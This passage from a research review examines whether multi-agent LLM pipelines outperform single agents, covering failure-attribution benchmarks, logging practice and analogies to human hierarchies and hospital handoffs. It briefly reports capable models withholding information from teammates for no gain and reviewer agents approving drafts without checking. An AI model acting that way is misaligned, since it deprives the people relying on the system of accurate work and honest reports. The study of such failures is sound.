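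The largest gains come from work that agents can divide. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a single agent succeeded on 34.9% of financial analysis tasks and a team with an orchestrator on 63.1%. The single agent ran one search after another and covered too little material, while the team searched in parallel. On the Minecraft planning test, where each step depends on the last, the single agent succeeded on 56.8% of tasks and the teams on 17.0% to 34.6%. Across six benchmarks and four team designs, large gains and losses offset each other, and the average change was −0.3%.

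On the financial task, agents that exchanged no messages, and whose outputs the software merely joined together, scored 57% higher than the single agent. The orchestrated team scored 81% higher, so about 70% of the team's gain required no communication between agents.

It's also unclear whether the two systems used equal numbers of tokens. The paper says in one place that it matched iterations and in another that it matched total tokens. Yet it reports 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the orchestrated team, although both succeeded on about 46% of tasks overall. With equal token use, these figures would have been almost the same. Under the rule for crediting gains, the financial result remains unresolved, because a single agent with three times as many tokens might have searched just as widely.

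Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. On software engineering and command-line tasks, this threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues), the 2026 journal version, describes the threshold as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

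That modesty is warranted, because some results don't fit the threshold. On office tasks, the single agent scored 62.9%, well above the threshold, yet agents that debated did slightly better, at 66.4%. On command-line tasks, the single agent scored 34.4%, below the threshold, yet an orchestrated team did worse, at 27.8%. Chance probably also contributes to the pattern. The software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks per configuration, so a single agent that got lucky would score above the threshold and make any team look worse.

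*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) compares strengthening one agent with adding more. Suppose nine agents each answer yes-or-no questions slightly better than chance. They vote in groups of three, and the three group verdicts go to a second vote. In this model, each layer of voting multiplies the small advantage over chance by 1.5 if errors are independent, so two layers multiply it by 2.25. If giving one agent nine times the computation only doubles its advantage, the team is more accurate.

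If the agents in each group all succeed or fail together half the time, each layer multiplies the advantage by only 1.25. Nine agents then reach only 1.56, and the single agent does better. Poor messages can do even more harm, because once each vote has more than a one-in-six chance of being misread, every added layer makes the result less accurate, even if the agents' errors are independent. The authors tested the theory only in simulations, but it explains why small differences between systems could lead to opposite conclusions about whether adding agents helps.

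Combining different models may help because they make different mistakes. *MoCo* (2026), a toolkit for collaboration between models, reports that most strategies beat models working alone in 61% of model-dataset combinations on average, and that the best gained up to 25.8%. But a count of wins does not show whether the improvement came from collaboration or from extra computation. In a small trial by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, mixing a Llama and a Qwen model made their errors less alike but raised voting accuracy by only 0.3 points.

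### Evidence split among agents

When every agent has the same evidence, messages can't add information in the strict sense, so the fairest test of communication gives each agent something the others lack. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built such a test, in which five agents chose between four candidates. All five saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate. Six other criteria favoured the right one, but each agent saw only two of those. An agent relying on its own view would usually choose wrongly, even though the ten criteria together pointed to the right candidate.

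The test included a placebo debate, which replaced each message with one of the same length in characters from a different case. The test covered 200 cases, and all the agents ran on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Tokens per case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Guessing | 25.0% | – |
| Debate with placebo messages | 24.8% | 34,819 |
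| Debate with real messages | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote of 30, split evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Vote of 5, split evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |

At nearly equal cost, debate scored 18.2% and a vote scored 1.0%. A larger vote did worse than a smaller one because most agents were wrong in the same way. Messages about unrelated cases did better than the real ones, so the equal-cost comparison alone does not show that communication helped.

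The placebos were unrelated messages with no useful content. In the first round, 79% of answers named the wrong candidate that the shared evidence favoured. When all five agents named that candidate, each abandoned it 4% of the time after reading the others' real messages and 63% of the time after reading placebos. The placebos therefore often led agents to abandon a shared mistake, but left their accuracy at about chance. The real messages mostly confirmed the mistake, because every agent mentioned all of its private evidence in only 6% of cases.

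With 200 cases, the 6.6-point gap between placebo and real messages could be due to chance, and the placebo debate used 48% more tokens. The failure to combine the evidence is clear, though, at least for this model. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model did no better in an exploratory run of 50 cases, scoring 0% when the evidence was split between agents and 100% when given all of it. It wrote 94% of its text as private reasoning that the other agents never saw.

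Stronger models don't necessarily share more information. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested groups of agents instructed to maximise their joint revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small incentives for sharing helped those models, while explicit communication rules roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked competence.

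The same model and debate procedure also ran on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, where all agents saw the same text. Debate scored 56.7% and the placebo 55.0%, so the content of the messages hardly mattered. A vote of 16 scored 58.1% with 29% fewer tokens. The clearest difference was that the debating agents ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. A developer who treats agreement as a sign of reliability would therefore be misled much more often by the debate.

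For the main example, this argues against dividing the filings among several agents if one can read them all.

### A verdict on the whole system

A comparison at equal cost shows a developer whether to keep a pipeline, but not which stages add nothing. In the earlier example, the pipeline got 80 of 100 reports right. The reviewer accounted for six of those, and the writer did not make the figures more accurate. If a single agent with the same tools and budget also got 80 right, the developer could replace the pipeline but would not learn that the reviewer had been useful.

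If the single agent gets only 70 right, the pipeline as a whole is worth its cost, even though the writer still only relays information. Replacing the writer with a fixed template would make the pipeline cheaper without making the figures less accurate. The single agent's budget would then have to shrink too to keep costs equal, so the pipeline's lead might exceed ten reports.

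## Records of real runs: what logs can and cannot show

Logs of past runs record the pipeline's real work, and a developer can read them without paying to run the pipeline again. But they record only what happened, so the developer still has to swap a stage's message or replace the stage to learn what would have happened without it.

### A catalogue of failures

The best-known study of this kind is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1,642 traces, or complete records of runs, from seven multi-agent frameworks. Experts read 150 of them without a fixed list of categories. Three annotators then labelled samples independently and revised the definitions until they mostly agreed (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The resulting taxonomy, MAST, has 14 types of failure in three groups. A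 language model used it to label the full collection.

| Group | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task's requirements; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
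| Checking the result | Stopping too early; missing or incomplete checks; incorrect checks |

Misalignment accounts for 32.3% of the failures labelled in the full collection and 36.9% in a subset of 210 traces. One run can have several labels, so these percentages don't show how many runs failed because of a bad handoff. The largest type in the group, at 13.2%, is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can also happen to an agent working alone. Ignoring another agent's input makes up only 1.9%. That figure may be too low, since an agent can acknowledge a message without using it, which is hard to notice in a log.

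A behavior labeled as a failure in the logs also may not have caused the run to fail. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to both successful and failed runs. Repeated steps were common in both (71% and 59% with Gemini 3 Flash), so they may be a normal part of exploring a problem. Verification failures, by contrast, strongly predicted that a run would fail. A taxonomy built only from incorrect runs, like the one in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), can't distinguish behaviors that predict failure from those that are also common in successful runs. The categories also depend on the systems studied. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three of the MAST types, including repeated steps, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

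Missing checks are the type closest to the relay problem. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequential pipeline that settled on a confident probability even though its later stages never checked whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. The log can show that the later stages didn't check, but not that a check would have changed the answer.

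### Naming the agent and the step

Failure attribution means identifying which agent caused a failure, and at which step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the first benchmark for it, Who&When, from 184 logs of failed runs. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of them before discussing the cases. They didn't rerun the systems, so they had to judge from the logs whether a correction would have prevented the failure.

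GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. It was better at finding the right step when it read one step at a time, but it still found that step in only 14.2% of cases. Random guessing, averaged the same way, would have scored about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step.

Results have improved a lot since. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which steps used which earlier information, then traces suspicious events forwards and backwards through that map. The table compares this method with the simplest one on all 184 logs, using GLM-5.2 for both.

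| | Whole log at once | DeFA |
|---|---|---|
| Right agent | 62.5% | 72.3% |
| Exact step | 17.9% | 52.7% |
| Within one step | 46.7% | 57.1% |
| Within three steps | 68.5% | 71.7% |

The 35-point lead on identifying the exact step shrinks to 10 points if a miss by one step counts as correct, so a developer who will read the neighbouring steps anyway gains much less than the 35-point lead suggests. But accepting the correct step or either neighbour is generous, since that allows up to three steps and about two-thirds of the logs have at most ten.

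Stronger models also do well without a special method. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 5 directly, and it found the exact step in 51% of the short logs and 36% of the long ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of about 63 short and 28 long logs, so one long log changes the result by about 3.6 points. In *ASCon*, a small trained model by Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) scored 81.0% for identifying the agent and 63.3% for identifying the step on another benchmark.

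The highest scores come from logs with planted errors. Who&When Pro (described in *ReCast*, 2026) contains 12,326 failed runs that researchers made by injecting an error into a successful run. Deng and colleagues' method found the exact step in 80.3% of a sample of 300. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found that injecting an error can leave traces. In the runs of one agent that plays text games, the recorded reasoning stopped at the faulty step, so a rule that picks the last step with any reasoning was right in 310 of 311 cases. Models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most 9 points, so this particular flaw probably explains little of the 80.3%.

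On a benchmark that mixes injected and natural failures, a classifier given only the words of one turn at a time found 66% of the injected errors and 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the injected errors and 55% of the natural ones. The injected and natural errors also differed in subject, but the result is a good reason not to expect 80% on a pipeline's own mistakes. A step's position can also help identify it as the faulty one, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports scores as a gain over guessing from position alone.

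### Which mistake counts as the cause

People often disagree about which steps in a log contributed to a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three annotators marked these steps. All three marked the same step in only 16.2% of cases, and 56.1% of the marked steps were marked by only one annotator. Agreement is much better on some tasks. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 for the critical step in one set of runs that averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 for programming runs that averaged 120. *DoVer* (2025) rechecked labels in Who&When and found many uncertain, partly because a log can contain several attempts with different strategies, each with its own mistake. It recommends testing a suspected cause by changing it and running the system again.

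Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. Suppose the researcher in the main example copies a debt figure wrongly, and the reviewer, whose job is to compare the figures with the filing, approves the report. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive error is the researcher's. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would choose the reviewer, because they look for the point at which failure became inevitable, and the mistake could still have been corrected until the review. Both answers are useful to a developer, who could repair either stage, but they don't settle who should be accountable to the client.

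Early mistakes are especially hard to find. In one system that Chen and colleagues studied, a model found the decisive step in 8% of cases when that step fell in the first third of the run and in 52% when it fell in the last third. An early planning error may look reasonable until something later fails.

Unreliable attributions can still be useful in aggregate. On one system's logs, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods were often wrong about individual runs, but they correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures, which is enough for a developer to decide which stage to test first.

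### A planner, an executor and a critic

Errors are easier to locate when every stage has to commit to an answer. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) ran 673 multiple-choice questions through a pipeline of three agents. The planner proposed an answer, the executor saw the question and that answer, and the critic saw the question and both earlier answers. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled the roles in eight combinations. Comparing each saved answer with the correct one shows where a wrong answer became right and where a right one became wrong. Barrak calls these changes repair and harm, respectively.

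The planner's error rate varied widely, from 0.8% for Gemini on programming questions to 40.5% for GPT-4o on AGIEval, a set of exam questions. Barrak reports a repair rate of 10.0% for Claude as executor and at most 5.2% for any other model in either role, without stating what these are percentages of. They correspond to whole numbers of AGIEval answers, and the resulting counts reproduce the final AGIEval scores exactly. They are therefore almost certainly shares of all answers, including those that needed no repair. Dividing by the answers that did need it gives a better picture:

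| Stage | Wrong answers received | Repaired | Right answers received | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 377 | 101 (27%) | 1,727 | 11 (0.6%) |
| Critic | 287 | 78 (27%) | 1,817 | 19 (1.0%) |

Accuracy rose from 82% after the planner to 89% after the critic, so on average the later stages did more than relay their input. In the two-state model from the section on planted errors, a critic with these rates would keep improving results until accuracy reached about 96%. But much of the repair may come from a stronger model answering the question again. When Gemini filled all three roles, the pipeline got 246 of the 263 AGIEval questions right, compared with 243 for Gemini alone.

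Barrak concludes that Claude is an excellent executor and Gemini a weak corrector. The comparison is unfair to Gemini, which as executor never followed GPT-4o, the planner that made the most mistakes. If each model's planning errors were spread evenly over its combinations, Claude received about 160 wrong answers and repaired half of them, while Gemini received about 75 and repaired 14%. On that assumption, Claude made about eight times as many repairs, but its repair rate was only about three and a half times as high. Gemini had also made many of the errors it received, as the planner in the same run.

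He also concludes that the planner is the main source of failure, partly because under his rule an error counts against the planner if no later stage repairs it. At least 198 of the 228 wrong final answers on AGIEval count against the planner for this reason. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, the same failures could count against the critic, because it had seen the question in all of these cases.

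The study found that accuracy was higher with structured handoffs, in which each agent has a defined role and passes on its answer in a fixed, validated format. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on the programming questions rose from 61.4% in a simple pipeline to 97.6% in the structured one. The average gain across the eight combinations was 17 points on programming, 4 on AGIEval and 2 on LogiQA, a set of logic questions.

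However, most of the gain on programming came before the first handoff. Claude got 53.5% of those questions right as a single model and 96.1% as the planner, the first agent in the structured pipeline. The planner's prompt probably explains this, perhaps because it left more room to reason. On LogiQA, Claude did no better as planner than alone, and structured handoffs changed the all-Claude pipeline's score by only 0.1 points. The study therefore gives good reason to save every stage's answer, but it is weak evidence that the format of a handoff improves accuracy.

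### Cheap measures of what a stage changed

Open-ended reports have no single letter to compare, so a developer might measure changes in the text instead. Suppose the writer expands a 300-word analysis into a 1,000-word draft and adds twelve empty claims, such as "management remains focused on efficiency". The reviewer compares all forty figures with the filing and changes a debt of $310 million to the correct $130 million. Four simple measures would give results like these:

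| Measure | Wordy writer | Careful reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim overlap: share of the output's five-word sequences that appear in the input | 10% | 99.5% |
| New claims: claims in the output that the input neither states nor implies | 12 | 1 |
| New claims used later: those that a later stage repeats or builds on | 12 | 0 |
| Surviving edits: share of the stage's changes still present in the final report | 100% | 100% |

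The writer did not make the figures more accurate, but it looks better than the reviewer on the first three measures and equal on the last. The reviewer's single correction hardly affects the overlap. It also can't count as "used later", because no stage follows the reviewer. For the same reason, the last stage's edits always survive.

If the reviewer instead sends the draft back with a comment, the writer types the correction and gets the credit for it. If the reviewer deletes a false claim, it adds no new claims. If all forty figures are right, a careful reviewer scores the same as one that never opened the filing.

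Counting the claims used by later stages measures influence rather than value, although it looks like the best of the four. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, this count would have credited the researcher for a planted false figure if the analyst had calculated a growth rate from it.

These measures are still useful for deciding what to test. Suppose a spot check shows that 5% of drafts contain a serious error. A reviewer that catches 70% of them should reject about seven drafts in 200. Such a reviewer would approve all 200 less than once in a thousand times, so if the log shows no rejections, the reviewer is very unlikely to be that good. This calculation depends on the error rate from the spot check. Planting errors in drafts would show what the reviewer does catch.

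### What developers report

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) reports similar problems in a system where a lead agent plans a search, subagents search in parallel and another agent adds citations. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions, and vague instructions from the lead agent led several subagents to repeat the same searches. Subagents can save their findings to files and pass on a reference, which avoids losing information each time an agent retells them.

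Anthropic reports that the system scored 90.2% higher than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on an internal test. It also reports that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance on a test of web browsing. The gain may therefore come largely from the extra computation, and Anthropic doesn't compare the system with a single agent using equal computation.

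When users complained that the agents missed obvious information, Anthropic's engineers at first couldn't tell whether the cause was poor search terms, poor sources or failing tools. They found out by recording complete traces. For privacy, they monitor the pattern of agents' decisions and interactions but not the contents of individual conversations, so they can learn less about whether a message was good.

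Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued against such designs the same month in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. It advises developers to give agents the full trace of earlier work, not only messages. It illustrates the problem with a game for which one agent draws a background and another draws a bird in a style that doesn't match. This example isn't a logged failure, and neither company published the records behind its account, so the two accounts are useful mainly as lists of things to look for.

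### What a log has to hold

Many logs contain only what each agent wrote. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When dataset can't be reliably attributed from such records. They collected 220 failed runs with complete traces, removed some of the information, and had a model look for the cause of each failure.

| Information available | Right agent | Exact step |
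|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Without agent settings and system design | 57% | 23% |
| Without the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Agents' inputs matter most for finding the step where an error occurred. If the writer leaves out the company's debt, only its input shows whether the writer received the researcher's figure. Letting the model rerun parts of the system raised its accuracy at identifying the exact step from 30.3% to 33.3%, a smaller gain than it got from seeing the inputs.

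For the later tests, a developer should save the following for every stage:

- the exact input, including the instructions, the earlier messages and any document as the agent saw it, after the software had shortened it
- the complete output, including comments and rejected drafts
- every tool call, with its arguments, its full result and any error
- the versions of the model, prompts, tools and pipeline code, along with settings such as temperature.

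A developer can replay a single stage from its saved inputs, even after a database has changed, if the tool results were saved too. The recorded versions show whether two runs used the same system, but a developer can't rerun a model that its provider has withdrawn, so it is safer to run the tests soon.

The developer also needs correct answers for a sample of runs, including successful ones. In Chen and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the exact step fell from 30.3% to 26.1% when the model wasn't given the right answer to the task.

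Tool records can also distinguish between two reviewers who both return a draft unchanged. If one opened the filing and the other didn't, only the first could have checked the draft's figures against it. The log may not show whether it checked all forty, but planting an error in the draft would test that.

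## Handoffs and layers in human organisations

Governments, companies and hospitals also pass work along chains of people. Economists and political scientists have argued, mostly from experience and simple models, that hierarchies lose information, but they have rarely measured how much. Medical researchers have counted what goes wrong when one clinician hands a patient over to another, and their results are more mixed.

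### Reports that rise through a hierarchy

The economist Gordon Tullock spent nine years in the US Foreign Service before writing *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965), which compares official reporting to the children's game of "whispering down the lane". In a passage quoted by Econlib, he expects error to grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain and with the complexity of the message. In the simplest chain, such as the noisy one described earlier, error grows more slowly than that as people are added, because each new link adds less error than the one before.

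People's motives make the distortion of relayed information worse. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, divides officials into types, including "climbers", who want power, income and prestige, and "conservers", who want to keep what they have. He holds that officials inevitably distort what they relay, and that in many common conditions the distortions accumulate with each level. The people at the top may then get reports that are too optimistic and too close to what they already believed.

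Suppose 30% of an agency's projects are in trouble. Reports go through six officials in turn, each of whom always passes on good news but passes on bad news only 80% of the time. The director hears about 26% of the troubled projects. If no bad news arrives about a project, the chance that it is in trouble is still 24%, so the director learns very little from the absence of bad news. A director who knows about the bias can allow for it, but still can't tell which of the other projects are failing.

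Messages can be distorted even when nobody has a motive to distort them. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6*, Downs also expected significant distortion when many officials each condense a message a little before passing it on. He recommended redundant channels and ways around the intermediate levels. These look wasteful on an organisation chart, but people at the top need them to find out how much the official channel distorts. Tullock favoured checking subordinates' work at random and without warning.

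Downs and Tullock offer hypotheses and examples but don't estimate how much a typical level distorts information. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a well-documented case of a blocked channel. After foam struck the shuttle during launch, engineers asked for images of the damage. Government Executive's *Speak No Evil* (2004) reports that NASA turned them down because they had not shown a "mandatory need" and had not used the proper channels. The accident board found that people of lower standing faced especially strict demands for data, which kept warnings from moving up. The hierarchy prevented the engineers from getting an outside signal, which is worse than distorting a message they already had.

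### Control loss and the size of firms

Oliver Williamson turned the argument into a model in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967). He took the idea partly from Bartlett's experiments on retelling, in one of which a drawing of an owl had become a recognisable cat after eighteen people had copied it in turn. Let a be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. In a firm with n levels, the share of the owner's intentions that survives to the bottom is

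A = aⁿ⁻¹.

If every manager has s subordinates, the firm has sⁿ⁻¹ production workers and an effective output of (a·s)ⁿ⁻¹. Another level multiplies the workforce by s but output by only a·s, so at some point the extra wages exceed the extra revenue.

Suppose each manager has five subordinates and earns 1.5 times as much as they do, and a production worker who did exactly what the owner wanted would produce goods worth three times the worker's wage. If each level carries out 90% of what the level above intends, the most profitable firm has seven levels and 15,625 production workers. At 80%, it has four levels and 125 production workers. Lowering the fraction from 90% to 80% therefore shrinks the most profitable workforce by a factor of 125. This sensitivity is a problem because nobody knows the actual fraction.

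Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, points out that Williamson's model assumes the loss without explaining it. Later economists tried to derive it from incentives. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz, for example, modelled managers as supervisors who discover with some probability how much of the week an employee has worked. The supervisors may shirk too, so someone has to supervise them. Mookherjee concludes that this work has not yet fully explained the loss.

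Williamson also assumed that losses accumulate, with nothing to offset them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) defend that assumption in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*. They find it odd to suppose that if 10% of a director's instructions reach a manager garbled, those instructions could still reach the worker intact. Because they think a copy can't be more faithful than its original, they reject a rival model by Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller, in which effective monitoring lets a firm grow without losing efficiency.

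This is true of a worker who hears only the manager's version. A worker who can also read the director's memo may well correct the manager's mistake, which is the purpose of Downs's redundant channels. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also argue from a simulation that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment, because its leaders lose the information needed to diagnose the problem. The strength of that conclusion depends on the equation behind it.

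Of all this work, Williamson's model applies most directly to software, because he says control loss occurs even when subordinates fully share their superiors' aims. Limited attention and imperfect messages are enough to cause it. A chain of agents has both, and the same remedy is available, since a developer can give every agent the original instructions.

### Conclusions without their evidence

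A report can mislead the person at the top even if it is accurate at every level. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon describe "uncertainty absorption", in which someone draws inferences from evidence and passes on only the inferences. The recipient has little means of checking them and has to decide how far to trust the person who made them. That person gains influence because everyone further along treats the inferences as facts.

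Suppose eight teams are building parts of one product. Each team leader is 80% confident of finishing on time and reports "on schedule". The director sees eight favourable reports and expects to launch on time. If the teams' delays are independent, the chance that all eight finish on time is only 17%. Each leader's report is reasonable, but it leaves out the 80% estimate the director needs to work this out.

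The Columbia inquiry found an example in a slide that Boeing engineers prepared for NASA managers during the flight. The engineers wrote in the heading that test data indicated "conservatism" about damage to the shuttle's tiles. In the last lines, they gave the foam's volume as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests, so the debris was 640 times larger than anything tested. A manager who read only the heading would have seen the conclusion but not the main reason to doubt it.

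March and Simon didn't regard uncertainty absorption as a malfunction. An executive who had to examine all the evidence behind every conclusion could not run a large organisation. They expected absorption to happen closest to the source when the data are complex and the organisation's vocabulary describes them poorly. Outsiders are also least able to check the result under those conditions.

The mechanism does not depend on careers, so we should expect it among agents too. The radiology sentences that grew more certain with each paraphrase look much like it. It is easier to undo in software, though, because the writer in the main example can open the filing in seconds if the analyst links to the relevant table, while a human executive may need a week to get the engineers' data.

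### Seventy agreements in Oakland

Approvals are another kind of handoff. In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky followed a federal programme that in 1966 promised Oakland, California, about $23 million for public works and 3,000 jobs for unemployed residents. The programme produced few of the jobs, although hardly anyone opposed its aims. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points that required 70 separate agreements, or clearances, from the participants. They treated the clearances as independent and multiplied their probabilities, as in the argument about compounding errors.

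| Chance of each agreement | Chance of all 70 | Agreements that bring the chance below half |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 6 million | 4 |
| 90% | 0.06% | 7 |
| 95% | 2.8% | 14 |
| 99% | 49.5% | 69 |

On these numbers, it would be surprising if any federal programme succeeded. Many do, so something must be wrong with the calculation. Elinor Bowen replied in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox* (1982) that officials ask again after a refusal, combine several approvals into one package, scale down the proposal, and use early agreements to make later ones more likely.

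Repeated attempts greatly improve the odds. If each of the 70 clearances has an 80% chance of being granted, the chance of obtaining all of them with a single attempt at each is 1 in 6 million. If the applicant can try three times for each, with independent results, each clearance has a 99.2% chance and the chance of obtaining all 70 rises to 57%. Combining the 70 into ten packages, each still with an 80% chance, raises the chance of obtaining everything to 11% with one attempt per package and 92% with three.

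Independence matters here as much as it did in the original calculation. If 1% of clearances depend on an official who will refuse however often the applicant asks, persistence alone can't raise the programme's chance of success above 49.5%. A developer who retries a failed stage with the same model and the same input faces a similar limit, because some failures will recur.

Alexander (1989) reviewed the model again in *Improbable Implementation* and found no empirical basis for the probability estimates. He also concluded that the supposed proof depends on its assumptions and computations. So the Oakland case shows that many approvals can delay a popular programme, but the famous percentages and those that favour Bowen's argument are all calculated from assumptions, not measured.

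The calculation also treats every refusal as a loss, even when an engineer refuses to approve an unsafe building, which is what the clearance is for. A clearance that nobody ever refuses raises the programme's chance of completion in this model, even though it is only a relay and takes time.

### Hospital handoffs with and without a structure

Doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift, and a forgotten test result can do immediate harm. I-PASS is a programme that trains junior doctors to hand over in a fixed order: illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness with plans for what might go wrong, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor restates the main points and asks questions, so the outgoing doctor can hear any misunderstandings.

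Starmer and colleagues (2013) recorded 33.8 medical errors per 100 admissions at one children's hospital before a handoff programme and 18.3 afterwards. A larger trial, *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014), covered 10,740 admissions at nine children's hospitals in the United States and Canada.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
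|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable injuries from care | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Non-preventable injuries from care | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Errors fell by 23% and preventable injuries by 30%, while the time spent on each patient's handoff hardly changed (2.4 minutes before and 2.5 after). The study compared each hospital with its own past and had no control hospitals, so other changes could have caused part of the improvement. Healthier patients or laxer recording are unlikely explanations, because the rate of non-preventable injuries stayed stable. Other safety measures remain a possible explanation, since they too would have reduced only preventable injuries.

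Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. The programme also included workshops, simulations, observation with feedback and a publicity campaign, so the trial didn't isolate the effect of the fixed order. This matters for agents because a developer can easily copy the five headings but not the training, and the structured ledger in Liu's experiment barely helped.

Later studies broadly agree, but their measures or effects were weaker. Starmer and colleagues reported in 2023 that handoff-related harms fell by 47% across 32 hospitals, in adult medicine as well as paediatrics, but this time they relied on doctors' own reports. Parent and colleagues (2018) ran a randomised trial of a version of I-PASS in eight intensive care units. Clinicians were less often unprepared because of a poor handoff, but patients' time in intensive care and on ventilators did not change.

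### A new person sometimes notices

Replacing an anaesthetist in the middle of an operation can add information as well as lose it. Cooper and colleagues (1982), in *Critical Incidents Associated with Intraoperative Exchanges of Anesthesia Personnel*, examined 1,089 reported incidents, of which 96 involved a relief anaesthetist. In 28 of these, the relief anaesthetist discovered an error or the cause of a problem, which the person already in the room had evidently missed. In 10, the change of staff had caused or contributed to the problem. The ratio isn't a fair estimate of benefit to harm, since people may be more willing to report a mistake that a colleague caught than one they introduced themselves.

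More recent studies reach opposite conclusions because they are designed differently. Jones and colleagues (2018) compared operations with and without a complete change of anaesthetist, using 313,066 operations in Ontario. Patients died, were readmitted or had a major complication after 44% of operations with a complete change and 29% of the others. Difficult operations last longer, so they are more likely to run into a shift change. Adjusting for such differences cut the gap to 6.8 percentage points.

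Meersch and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned patients at 12 German hospitals to a complete change of anaesthetist or no change. Serious outcomes followed 30% of operations with a change and 33% of those without (95% interval for the difference, −6.8 to +1.9 points). The interval excludes the 6.8-point increase seen in Ontario, so much of the harm there probably came from the kind of operation. The interval also includes zero, so the trial doesn't show that a change helps. A developer who compares long and short agent runs in a log may likewise blame handoffs for failures caused by task difficulty, since harder tasks need more handoffs.

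### When two nurses check a dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these.

Only 36 of the 3,563, or 1%, got an independent check, in which the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. Another 92% got a "primed" check, in which the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by saying "this is five milligrams, isn't it?" The remaining 6% got an incomplete check or none. Primed checks did not measurably reduce errors compared with a single nurse. The 36 independent checks were too few to show whether those work better.

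Douglass and colleagues (2018) planted medication errors in a simulated emergency and randomly assigned 43 pairs of nurses to single or double checking. Among nurses who checked alone, 46% missed a wrong vial, while none of those who double-checked did. When the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, 9% detected the error alone and 33% detected it with a second nurse, though with so few pairs this difference could be due to chance. Detecting the dose error requires a calculation and not just a look at the label. Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces medication errors.

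The distinction between primed and independent checks also applies well to agent pipelines. A reviewer agent that reads the analyst's conclusion first is making a primed check. In experiments by Gong and colleagues, asking a model to answer before it saw the draft did not prevent the draft from misleading it. A safer design has the second agent calculate the figure without seeing the first agent's answer, and uses a program to compare the two.

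### Layers that see only the exceptions

In the examples so far, each level handles everything that passes through. Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) describes a better reason to have levels. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass on only those they can't solve. The next level solves rarer problems and passes on the rest. Each level has to produce enough to cover its own wages and training, and asking for help takes the helper's time whether or not the helper knows the answer.

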